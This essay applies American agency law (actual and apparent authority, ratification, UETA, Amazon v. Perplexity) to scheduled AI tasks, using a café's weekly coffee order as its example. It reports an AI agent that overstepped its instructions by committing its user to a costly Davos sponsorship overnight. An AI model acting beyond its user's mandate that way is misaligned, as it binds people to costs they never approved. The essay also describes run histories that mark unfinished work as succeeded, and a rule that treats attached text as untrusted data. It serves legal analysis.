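# What the law of agency on actual and apparent authority implies for recurring autonomous AI tasks

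## What is a recurring AI task, and what does the law mean by authority?

A recurring AI task is a saved instruction that an AI system carries out repeatedly, on a schedule or whenever some event occurs, while the person who wrote it is doing something else. People use such tasks to sort an inbox every morning, check new computer code as it arrives, or buy the same goods each week. The law of agency is the body of rules on when one person's act changes another person's legal position, as when an employee signs an order and the employer owes the money. Courts have long applied these rules to people who act for someone who is absent. A recurring task also runs in its user's absence, so agency law is a natural place to look when a user and a supplier disagree about whether the user must pay.

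That disagreement becomes more likely as an instruction ages. In June, software will still follow an instruction its user wrote in January, even if the user would no longer give it.

Even a recent instruction can cause problems. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools; the name implies nothing about its legal status. While Heyneman slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The task was a one-off and the instruction was only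 hours old, so the problem was the instruction's scope. With a recurring task, the user faces that problem and also has to deal with the instruction's age.

### How a recurring task works

The user, meaning the person or firm in whose name the task acts, begins by writing and saving a prompt. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, packages the prompt with the code repositories the task needs and with "connectors", which are links to the user's accounts on other services, and calls the package a cloud scheduled task. Because nobody will be there to answer questions when the task runs, Anthropic tells users to make the prompt self-contained and explicit about what success looks like. Anthropic launched the feature on 14 April under the name "routines" (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing routines in Claude Code*), and parts of the product still use that name.

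A recurring task also needs a trigger. The simplest is a clock, which might start the task every hour or every Monday at nine. Anthropic also lets another program start a task through an API call (a request sent over the internet), and lets events on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, start one. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes clock schedules and triggers based on events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, and limits a user's event-triggered tasks to a combined 720 runs a day. OpenAI's event triggers are new. CMOtech reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's scheduled tasks did not support webhooks, the automatic messages by which one service tells another that something has happened. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes clock schedules, monitors that fire when a matching email arrives, and monitors that follow a topic such as the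 news or local events. All three companies can run tasks on their own servers while the user's computer is off.

A run is one execution of the task, and it begins when the trigger fires. Anthropic normally opens a new session for each run and gives the model the saved prompt as its assignment, so the model ordinarily won't see what the user said in other conversations. Products differ in what earlier information a run can use, which will matter when deciding what an AI agent had reason to know. OpenAI's monitoring tasks can use information from earlier runs. Google's agent can draw on past chats, connected apps and websites where the user is signed in, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page that still uses the product's older name.

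Anthropic adds a rule that the firing of a trigger proves only that an authorised session on the user's account stored the prompt at some earlier time. Under this rule, the prompt counts as the run's assignment but not as the user's live approval of any particular action.

A run needs accounts to act outside the conversation. When a user creates a cloud task, Anthropic includes every connector the user has already set up, and the run can both read and write through them, so a cautious user has to remove the ones the task does not need. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* describes app connections that stay off until the user turns them on. In both products, the accounts are the user's own. Anthropic warns that whatever a task does through them "appears as you", so a code change carries the user's GitHub name and a Slack message comes from the user's Slack account. Phone calls are an exception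 in at least one product. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, reports that Gemini identified itself as an AI when it called car dealerships.

The rules on when a run must stop and ask the user have changed considerably during 2026. An October version of Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* still listed cloud runs as having no permission prompts. Under the newer rules, a cloud run usually starts in "auto mode", in which a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. The run still stops for some actions and after repeated blocks. For tasks on the user's own computer, Anthropic suggests a trial run in which the user clicks "always allow" at each prompt, so that later runs skip most prompts. Approvals given on the first day can then cover months of actions, though the user can revoke them. At OpenAI, a task may need approval to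 send a message or change outside data, in which case it pauses until the user approves.

Google has moved fastest towards shopping. It launched its agent as Gemini Spark in May and renamed it Tasks in October. On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that the agent was now free in six countries, with new features, including making purchases, starting in the United States. Steele reports that users can set a budget and that Gemini needs human approval before it gives out payment details. Google warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

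Afterwards the user can look at a history of runs. Anthropic marks a run as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure, even if the work was not done, so the user has to open the run and read it to find out what happened.

### Three parties and three routes to a binding act

In agency law, a legal agent acts on behalf of a principal and deals with third parties. The standard American account is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a systematic statement of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal manifests assent to having an agent act for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

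The key word in that definition is "manifests". A person manifests assent or intention by expressing it to someone else through words or conduct. A nod counts, and so does paying the same invoice for years, but a wish that the principal keeps private does not. Control means that the principal may keep giving instructions after the work starts, and the legal agent has a duty to follow the lawful ones. The relationship is also fiduciary, so the legal agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The definition covers persons, and whether it can also cover software is a separate question.

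A legal agent's act can bind the principal by three routes.

Actual authority is the ordinary kind of authority. A dentist tells the receptionist to reorder gloves whenever the cupboard runs low. The receptionist orders ten boxes, and the dentist owes the price. The receptionist has actual authority because, when placing the order, they reasonably believe, based on what the dentist said, that the dentist wants it placed.

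Apparent authority can exist even when the principal has forbidden the act. Suppose the owner of a furniture shop gives a manager a badge and a desk on the sales floor but privately tells her never to discount by more than 10 per cent, and she sells a customer a sofa at 15 per cent off. The sale binds the shop if the customer reasonably believed she could set that price and the belief traces back to something the owner did, such as giving her the badge and desk. Because the belief must trace back to the principal, people cannot create authority just by claiming to have it, so a stranger who walks in and says he is the manager does not bind the shop.

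Ratification is approval given after the act. Suppose a storm damages a roof while the homeowner is abroad, and a neighbour hires a roofer in the homeowner's name without permission. The homeowner returns, learns what the neighbour agreed and at what price, and tells the roofer to carry on. That approval binds the homeowner as if the neighbour had had authority from the beginning.

### Whose belief counts

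Actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed, and apparent authority on what the third party reasonably believed. These beliefs often agree, but they can differ. Suppose the dentist tells the receptionist on Tuesday to stop buying from a glove company, and the receptionist orders from it anyway on Wednesday. The receptionist can no longer reasonably believe that the dentist wants the order, so there is no actual authority. But the glove company has filled the same order every month for two years and hasn't been told of the change. It may still reasonably believe that the receptionist can place the order, in which case there is apparent authority. There can also be actual authority without apparent authority, as when the receptionist buys gloves for the dentist at a shop where nobody has heard of the dentist.

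The law has both tests because the legal agent and the third party have different information. The legal agent has to know whether it may act, and can judge only from what the principal has let the agent know. The third party usually cannot hear their communications, so it has to rely on what the principal has let outsiders see.

Neither test depends on what the principal privately wants at the moment of the act. If the dentist no longer wants to use the glove company but hasn't said so, and the receptionist has no reason to suspect it, the receptionist's next order is still within actual authority. A change of mind affects actual authority when the agent learns of it, or when events should have made the agent suspect it.

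Under the Restatement, the agent must hold the belief "at the time of taking action". An instruction from January may well support an act in June, but a court would ask whether the belief was reasonable in June, given what the agent had reason to know by then. For a weekly task, that question arises separately each week. Anthropic's rule about stored prompts serves a different purpose from the legal rule. It limits what a run may take as approval in the middle of its work, while a human agent may often keep relying on an old instruction without asking again.

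### Four ways an instruction goes stale

A stale instruction is a saved instruction that no longer matches what the user wants or is based on facts that have changed. An instruction can become stale in at least four ways, which may overlap.

1. The facts change. A price doubles, a supplier changes hands, a shop closes on Mondays. Sometimes the fact is as small as the hour. Google fixes a schedule to the time zone where the user created it, so a user who moves abroad keeps the old clock until they edit the schedule. Anthropic notes that a local task set for 9am might run at 11pm if the computer was asleep all day.
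2. The user's wishes change. Nothing outside has moved, but the user has found a better product or lost interest, and has not edited the task.
3. The user loses the position or the capacity to give the instruction. An employee who set up a purchasing task leaves the firm, an owner sells the business, or a user falls gravely ill or dies. Anthropic ties its cloud tasks to an individual account and does not share them with teammates, so colleagues may not know what a departing employee has left running.
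4. The user forgets that the task exists. In one case a user may never have known: OpenAI says that connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a "Weekly finances update" that the user did not ask for.

These leave different traces. A run might come across a changed price, but a changed wish may exist only in the user's head. Loss of position is usually recorded somewhere, though perhaps not where the AI agent can read it. Forgetting differs from the others because a forgotten task may still be doing exactly what its user would want, and the user's silence could mean either that they have forgotten the task or that they are content with it.

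Automatic stops in current products mostly depend on connections, subscriptions or activity rather than on the user's wishes. Anthropic switches a task off after 72 hours without a working GitHub connection and pauses tasks while a subscription is paused. Google pauses schedules when a user drops to a plan without the feature. OpenAI may pause inactive tasks. Its monitoring tasks come closer to following the user's wishes, because they can stop at an end condition the user defined in advance. One of Anthropic's smaller tools deletes recurring tasks after seven days. A task with a live subscription, working connections and no end date can continue for as long as the provider offers the service.

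### The café's weekly order

In January, a café owner sets up a recurring task in which an AI agent orders 40 kg of coffee every Monday from one named supplier at $20 a kilo, or $800 in total. She sets a $900 cap and lets the task order through the café's account. She approves these orders in advance, so the task runs without stopping for her approval. (A product that requires approval before releasing payment details would still stop.)

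The terms are clear enough in January, but they leave open what the $100 between the expected price and the cap is for. It would cover either a rise to $22.50 a kilo or five extra kilos at the old price. The owner did not write down which she had in mind, and quite possibly had not considered either.

She is the user, and if the law of agency applies she is the principal. The supplier is the third party. The AI agent's role is roughly that of the dentist's receptionist. The provider, the company that supplies and runs the AI system, has no counterpart in the dentist's surgery, although it decides how runs start and when they must stop to ask. Google, one such provider, tells users in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, which covers a related browsing feature, that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, but the coffee supplier is not a party to that arrangement.

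Each Monday, the owner, the AI run and the supplier have different information. The owner knows what she wants, if she has thought about the coffee order. The run has the January instruction, the café's account and whatever it looks up. The supplier sees an order for the usual amount, in the café's name and from an account it recognises, but cannot tell from the order whether the owner typed it that morning.

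## Is an AI agent an agent in the eyes of the law?

Suppose the café owner refuses to pay for one of her Monday orders, arguing that the AI agent no longer had authority to place it. Her argument assumes that software can have authority, and under current American law it almost certainly can't. The usual view is that an AI agent is a tool, and an order sent through a tool is the user's own order. Treating the AI agent as a tool could leave the owner worse off than if she had hired a person to buy the coffee.

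### The definition, part by part

Software comes closest to meeting the American Law Institute's definition of agency (two persons, assent, control, consent and a fiduciary duty) on control. Desai and Riedl (2026) note in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that a principal must be able to instruct the agent, assess its work and end the relationship. The café owner can rewrite the prompt, read the run history and delete the task. Control depends on her right to direct the work, so she can be asleep during a run, just as employers don't watch their buyers all day. Desai and Riedl add that programmers can make software report information to its user and leave it much less room to disobey than a human agent has.

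Between humans, a lack of control can be enough to defeat a claim of agency. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement as its sole Reporter, gives an example in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, an essay from about the time the Restatement appeared. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a woman sued over a website message that accused her of owning looted paintings. She also sued a business that had given the site's operator $8,000 in sponsorship. The sponsorship contract gave the business no right to control what the operator published, so all the judges agreed that the operator was not its agent.

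The definition calls for assent "to another person", so the café owner can't satisfy this part unless the software is a person. Otherwise, she seems to supply the assent too, because her prompt contains much the same words as a note asking a human buyer to order 40 kg every Monday, and that note would be a manifestation of assent.

A corporation can be a person in this sense. The Restatement's definition in section 1.04, set out in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, covers individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities that have the legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations. Under comment e to the same section, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and treats animals and inanimate objects the same way. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) applies the same rule even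 to a program that serves as an intermediary.

Whether someone can be an agent in law depends little on skill. DeMott notes that a child with a minimum of ability can act as an agent, and can even bind an adult principal to a contract that the child could not make alone. Maritime law sometimes makes a ship itself liable, but under agency law the ship is still an instrumentality because it does not appoint or control "its" lawyer.

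The remaining requirement is consent. A legal agent who consents takes on obligations to the principal, and software cannot owe any. This is true even though an AI model can decline a request or stop halfway through a run, which may look like a human buyer turning down a job or resigning from it. The provider can owe obligations because it is a company, but its consent would make the company the legal agent, not the software.

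Anyone who meets the requirements for being an agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty of loyalty as a result, so the duty is not a further requirement. A developer can train a model to put its user's interests first, and that may work well in practice, but the user has no legal claim against the model when it fails to do so.

### Could the law treat software as a person?

The Restatement leaves some room for change. Powell notes that comment e qualifies its classification of programs with the words "At present". He also traces the comment's reasoning to an article about programmed machines that only respond to their internal programming and to outside settings. Powell calls such machines automated and distinguishes them from autonomous systems, which can operate in unfamiliar surroundings and react to events nobody anticipated. He thinks the drafters of the Restatement considered only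 automated machines.

Powell has a good point on the facts. An AI agent that negotiates a sponsorship overnight, as Sebastian Heyneman's did, is not much like the software of 2006. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom Desai and Riedl cite, had already reached a similar view in 2011. They concluded that as artificial agents became more independent, the law would need to embrace personhood for them.

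A practical argument supports this too. A legal agent's power to bind has limits, and a user could invoke those limits if they applied to software. Suppose a run orders 4,000 kg of coffee instead of 40. If the software were a legal agent, the user could argue that no reasonable agent or supplier would have believed she wanted that much. If it is a tool, she needs another defence.

Powell also describes an indirect route proposed by the law professor Shawn Bayern. A person would set up a limited liability company, arrange for it to have no individual members, and leave an autonomous system in control. The company is a legal person, so it could act as an agent while the software made its decisions. This depends on the wording of each state's company law, and Powell concedes that legislatures could amend those laws to prevent it.

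The problem with the direct route is that autonomy doesn't seem to be the Restatement's test. Powell reads comment e as setting a threshold of autonomy. Yet the notes to the same section quote a philosopher on the real purposes and desires of animals, and still treat a dog as an instrumentality. One of the cases they cite counted a dog as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute. A dog isn't automated, but it lacks the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, and improving its abilities wouldn't change that. Software can have that capacity only if some legal authority, most likely a legislature, confers it.

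Even if the law made AI agents persons, the gain might be small, because personhood would not supply a human to answer for them. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulating AI agents. For two thousand years the law has recognised nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, and all of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, acts in practice but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human answers for it.

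### A tool that can bind its user

DeMott's position has hardly changed in twenty years. In the earlier essay she compared an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, she put the user in the same position as someone whose fax machine malfunctions. She also rejected a comparison with employees who go off on business of their own, which lawyers call a frolic. An employer may escape liability for an employee's frolic, but a user has no such defence for what software does.

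DeMott's new article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, applies the same view to current systems. Mik's review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), quotes its central claim that agentic AI is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and so the common-law agent of neither. DeMott's authorship gives this claim a lot of weight, but it also means that her article and the Restatement shouldn't count as two independent authorities.

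The comparison with a typewriter is about responsibility, so it holds even though a typewriter never chooses what to type. If a user could avoid liability by blaming the software's independent choices, the supplier would be left with a claim against something that cannot be sued. Treating the software as a tool leaves a person answerable for every transaction. DeMott also worries about borrowing from agency law piecemeal. Words such as "agent" and "authority" get their meaning from a set of connected rules, including the rule that a principal may be treated as knowing what the agent knows, and people who borrow the words may not want the rules that come with them.

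She makes an exception for apparent authority, which she thinks could supply "anchor points for liability" when a person holds out a tool in dealings with others. The Restatement's wording gives this some support, because it defines apparent authority as a power held by "an agent or other actor", so the actor need not be a true agent. The idea would help a supplier whose customer says that the software departed from its instructions, because the supplier never saw those instructions and cannot check the claim.

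Mik, a contract scholar, agrees that the software is a tool and therefore thinks the exception may be redundant. If the owner used a tool to order coffee, she is liable as its user, and the supplier needn't prove anything about authority. Apparent authority also requires the outsider to perceive two separate parties, and Mik doubts that people who deal with a company's software always do.

For an ordinary order, Mik seems right. The 4,000 kg order is less clear. Apparent authority is limited because the supplier's belief must be reasonable. The rule that users answer for their tools has no obvious limit of its own, so a court would have to find one in contract law, where a seller who knows that an order is a mistake generally can't enforce it. Under either approach, the court would then ask what the supplier could reasonably have thought. The two approaches differ more when the order looks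 normal and only the owner's wishes have changed.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts have had few chances to consider these questions. The leading decision is *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI agent that the court called the Assistant. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, when a user asks the Assistant to do something like find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

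Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction that barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the district court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted.

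On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. However advanced the Assistant is, they wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed against Perplexity. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

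DeMott's view is close to the panel's, but the panel's decision is weak authority for a dispute about coffee. The judges were predicting the outcome on an early record, and they considered only the meaning of "access" in two computer statutes. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused, because Amazon's reading might have made ordinary users criminals. That reason would not apply to a dispute over a supplier's invoice, which carries no risk of prison.

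The facts also differ from those of a recurring task. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's observation that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user. The café's direction might be five months old. Cooley notes that greater autonomy, or direct communication between an AI company's servers and a website, could change the result. If the café's task runs on the provider's servers, they may contact the coffee supplier's site directly, and a court might find that the provider accessed it. The provider would still not be the buyer, because the order is in the café's name.

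The ruling helped Perplexity by focusing on its users. But the court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments added to McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against the users instead. A recurring task makes the problem worse because terms can change between runs. If the coffee supplier bans AI ordering in April, the owner may not notice, and the task will keep ordering every Monday.

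### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Legislatures dealt with automated contracts long before today's AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic messages "without review or action by an individual". This fairly describes an AI system running a recurring task. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. As DeMott notes, the Act's definition of a person does not include it, and the official commentary describes it as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it.

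Under section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract by dealing with each other, even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. So the café owner can't deny that a contract exists just because she was asleep on Monday morning and never saw the order, or because the supplier's own computer accepted it.

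Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The supplier may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. For instance, if the order came through the café's password-protected account, that is evidence that the order was the café's.

The official commentary on section 9 gives three examples of a purchase order that is attributable to the person in whose name it is sent. The person types the name, an employee types it with the person's authority, or the person's computer issues the order because it has been programmed to order goods when inventory data fall within set parameters. Attribution depends on authority for the employee's order but not for the computer's, which the law treats as the person's own act. This is called direct attribution, and the café's task looks much like the computer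 example.

Law outside the Act still determines the terms of the contract and the effect of the order, so the ordinary rules on mistake remain available. The Act's own rule on errors mainly protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. It gives the café owner no general right to undo what her own software did. A federal statute, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, likewise bars denying a contract effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

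The commentary to the uniform Act anticipates that programs might one day act autonomously and even devise new instructions for themselves, and it suggests that courts could interpret "electronic agent" to take account of this. The Act and its commentary say much less about a program that keeps doing exactly what its user told it to do, long after the user has stopped wanting it to.

### Where a stale run leaves the user

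That omission matters because a stale run is usually not a malfunction. If an AI agent invents an order, the user can at least say that the order was never hers. But when the café's task buys 40 kg from the named supplier at $20 a kilo, it does exactly what the owner instructed. The case for direct attribution is therefore strongest here, even though a human agent's authority might have ended in the same situation.

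Suppose the January instruction had also let the buyer use another roaster whenever the usual supplier ran out. In May the owner signs an exclusive deal with a new company and tells her staff at a meeting that all other coffee buying must stop. In June a human buyer who was at the meeting rings a roaster that has never heard of the café and orders 40 kg in the café's name. The buyer has no actual authority, because the owner has withdrawn it. The buyer has no apparent authority either, because the roaster has seen or heard nothing from the owner. The owner does not owe the $800 unless she later accepts the order.

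Suppose a recurring AI task does the buyer's job instead. Nobody edits its prompt after the meeting, and in June it orders the same coffee from the same roaster's website, using the café's name and payment card. If the law treats the software as a tool, the owner herself has placed the order. What she told her staff doesn't matter unless the roaster knew about it, so she may owe $800, without the protection that the law of authority would have given her.

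The difference is smaller with the café's usual supplier. It has filled the same order for months, so it could probably hold the owner to a human buyer's order through apparent authority anyway. In many everyday cases, the user will owe the same amount under direct attribution as under apparent authority. Using a tool leaves the user worse off than using a human agent mainly where the human's actual authority would have ended and the third party would have no reasonable belief, traceable to the user, that it continued.

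Courts may not go this far. Both the Restatement's comment and the uniform Act were written when programs were much simpler, and the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that there was little or no case law on how to ascribe responsibility for AI agents. A judge who thought it harsh to hold a user to a forgotten instruction could borrow the tests for authority by analogy, as DeMott is already willing to do with apparent authority. Businesses needn't wait for the courts to do this. For example, the café and its supplier could agree that an automated order lapses unless the owner has reconfirmed the task within the past three months.

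The doctrines are also useful whatever the software's legal status. For centuries courts have examined delegations that went wrong, and their rules reflect what they learned about what an absent person should specify and when someone acting for them should stop and ask. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on agency law and the economic theory of principal–agent problems to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. Desai and Riedl similarly treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They insist that the comparison is only an analogy, because software does not fear being sued or fired, and much of agency law relies on human agents having those fears.

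Desai and Riedl disagree with Kolt about the remedy. They say Kolt concludes that the law's ways of disciplining agents have no simple counterparts for software, and proposes broad principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. They find these principles too vague to build from, and object that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects third parties. They would rather rely on engineering. An AI agent can buy something only if the seller's system cooperates, so the programming interfaces between the two systems can restrict what the agent does. Desai and Riedl would also add loyalty to the values that developers train into their models.

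The analogy can also mislead the user. An owner who thinks of her software as a buyer may expect it to notice that the café has closed for repairs, or to mention that coffee is piling up in the storeroom. A good human buyer would do both, partly from duty and partly to avoid blame. The software will do so only if someone has designed the task that way and given each run access to the relevant facts.

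## How far does an old instruction authorise a new act?

If the café owner had hired a person to buy her coffee and given them the January instruction as a note, the note could still authorise an order in June. But by then the buyer would have to use both the note and whatever else they had learned since to work out what she wants.

### The moment that counts

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, actual authority depends on the agent's belief at the time of an act "that has legal consequences for the principal". Drawing up a shopping list has no legal consequences but sending the order does, so the test applies to the agent's belief when it sends the order. Section 3.01, on how authority is created, sets no limit on the age of the principal's manifestation, so one note can support fifty orders.

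Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* sets out in full, covers the scope of authority and adds a slightly earlier moment, "when the agent determines how to act". Scope depends on how the agent understands the principal's words and objectives at that moment. A human buyer usually decides and orders within a few minutes, so the two moments hardly differ, but a recurring task can separate them. On Anthropic's cloud, a run that reaches a permission prompt waits until someone answers it. If the owner answers on Thursday, her answer is a new manifestation, but the run may have chosen the order on Monday, using Monday's prices.

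It isn't obvious when a recurring task "determines how to act" at all. If a simple script sends an identical order form every week, the owner seems to have made the decision in January, and the software merely carries it out. But an AI run that opens the supplier's page, finds the usual coffee missing and picks something else seems to determine how to act itself. It makes that choice on Monday, using Monday's information, so it also interprets the January instruction then.

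The law treats the software as a tool, so the software has no belief for a court to assess. A workable substitute is to ask what a reasonable human buyer would have believed given the information available to the software during the run. This test can be used to judge whether a particular run stayed within what the owner had asked for, but it doesn't decide who owes the supplier money.

### Reading the words for what the principal wants now

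Section 2.02 also explains how an agent should interpret an instruction. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, even if it differs from the dictionary's. For example, if an agent knows that an owner always calls her dark roast "the usual", an instruction to order "the usual" means dark roast. If the agent doesn't know of any special meaning, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context. That context includes the circumstances of which the agent has notice and the agent's duty of loyalty.

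DeMott developed this into a general account in a 2014 essay, *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*. In her view, an agent must read instructions in the light of the principal's present wishes. Her examples involve a menagerie. Suppose the owner tells a buyer "Buy no more horses" because the stables are full, and a dealer then offers the buyer a pair of donkeys at a good price. Buying them would comply with the instruction literally, but a buyer who knows about the stables can't reasonably believe that the owner wants two more animals that need stalls.

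Discretion is limited in a similar way. Suppose the owner lets the buyer spend up to $100,000 on animals of the buyer's choice. The buyer can choose llamas over ostriches without asking anyone. But if the owner has since told the staff that she is terrified of snakes, the buyer has no authority to buy cobras, even if they are within budget. The original grant didn't mention snakes, but the buyer now knows more about what the owner wants.

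"Present wishes" here means the wishes that the agent has reason to know about. If an owner develops a fear of snakes but keeps it to herself, she may still have to pay for cobras that her agent buys under an earlier instruction.

DeMott contrasts instructions to an agent with wills, gifts, powers of appointment (powers to choose who will receive someone else's property) and contracts, whose words are fixed when someone makes them. A court reading a will asks what the testator meant when she signed it. A contract gives the other side rights under its words, so a buyer who regrets the price still owes it. An agent is in a different position. The agent has no stake of its own in the January note, and the owner may change the note whenever she likes, so holding her to its original sense would usually protect nobody. (The coffee supplier may need protection, but apparent authority provides that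 separately.)

An agent may look past the words of an instruction, but section 2.02 requires the agent's reading to be reasonable, which limits what they can excuse with "I thought you'd want it". Under section 8.09, the agent must also comply with the principal's lawful instructions. A buyer who was told to order coffee but thinks the café should switch to tea can argue with the owner or resign, but can't order tea instead.

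English law has also had to settle who bears the risk when an instruction is unclear. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and allowed some leeway on quantity to help them find a suitable ship. They shipped about 400 tons and he refused it. The House of Lords found for the agents because the order could bear the meaning they had given it and they had acted in good faith. Checking with the merchant would have been slow, since a letter to Mauritius took weeks. Communication was much quicker by 1983, when Lord Justice Goff thought in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* that someone who can see that an instruction is ambiguous, and can easily check, may have to do so before relying on their own reading.

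AI runs fall between the two cases. A run can message the owner in a second, but she may be asleep, and many tasks are set up so that she won't have to answer.

### What a saved prompt leaves out

Under DeMott's rule, a principal doesn't have to keep rewriting instructions. The café's buyer knows that the café closes for a week in August and skips that order. When the buyer hears the owner complain about bitter coffee, they ask whether she still wants the same beans. The buyer learns these things by being around, without a new note.

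A run receives only the information somebody has arranged for it to have. Some products let the AI agent read past chats or connected accounts, but a run may have little more than the January text. A reasonable person given only that text might order 40 kg for a café that is closed. The run's reading is then reasonable on its information, and the fault is that it had too little. So the owner, often without realising it, takes back the work of keeping the instruction up to date, which agency law had spared her.

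Having access to information is also not the same as having notice of it. Suppose the café's email is connected to the task, and a message about the August closure is in the inbox. A human buyer who had read the message would have notice of the closure, but one who only had the password might not, unless checking the inbox was part of the job or something else had made them suspicious. So it matters whether the prompt tells the run to check for closures, and whether anything the run did read should have led it to look.

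Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that law and computer science both have to deal with under-specification, because nobody can list every acceptable act in advance. Agency law fills the gaps with what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. AI developers try to fill them with alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour to fit human values and also makes the model better at inferring the unstated part of a request.

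They give groceries as an example of what can still go wrong. A request to buy eggs might sensibly imply "at the best cost". But if bird flu then makes eggs much more expensive, the AI agent has to weigh the higher price against going without a staple food, and the old request doesn't settle which to choose. In one real case they mention, a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Some customers might pay that, but it would be odd to assume so without asking.

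Anthropic's rule that a saved prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during a run partly matches the legal approach. Under both the rule and section 2.01, the instruction written in January doesn't by itself settle whether every act on a Monday in June is authorised.

The rule is stricter than the law in one respect. If the owner's note to a human buyer had included "I approve any order up to $900", the buyer could have relied on that sentence for months, but under the rule the same sentence in a saved prompt doesn't count as the owner's consent when an action in the run needs it.

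In another respect, Anthropic's rule requires less than agency law does. A human agent has to consider whether the principal still wants the order, while Anthropic's rule concerns where an approval came from. A prompt can therefore satisfy the rule long after its author has stopped wanting the coffee. For actions that don't need separate approval, the run can continue with the assignment.

Recurring tasks also handle later messages differently from the law. A program that starts a task through Anthropic's API can attach text, and so can a user who clicks "Run now". Claude receives that text labelled as untrusted data and is directed not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt tells it to. So an owner who clicks "Run now" and types "only 20 kg today" may still get 40 kg, whereas a human buyer would have to follow the newer instruction. The precaution makes sense for the API, because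 anyone who obtains the task's access token can send text to it. The owner can avoid the problem by editing the prompt, or by writing in January that runs should follow any change of quantity in the attached text.

### Steps that nobody mentioned

Implied authority, a kind of actual authority, lets an agent take some steps that the instruction doesn't list. Section 2.02 covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. In Open Casebook's example, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

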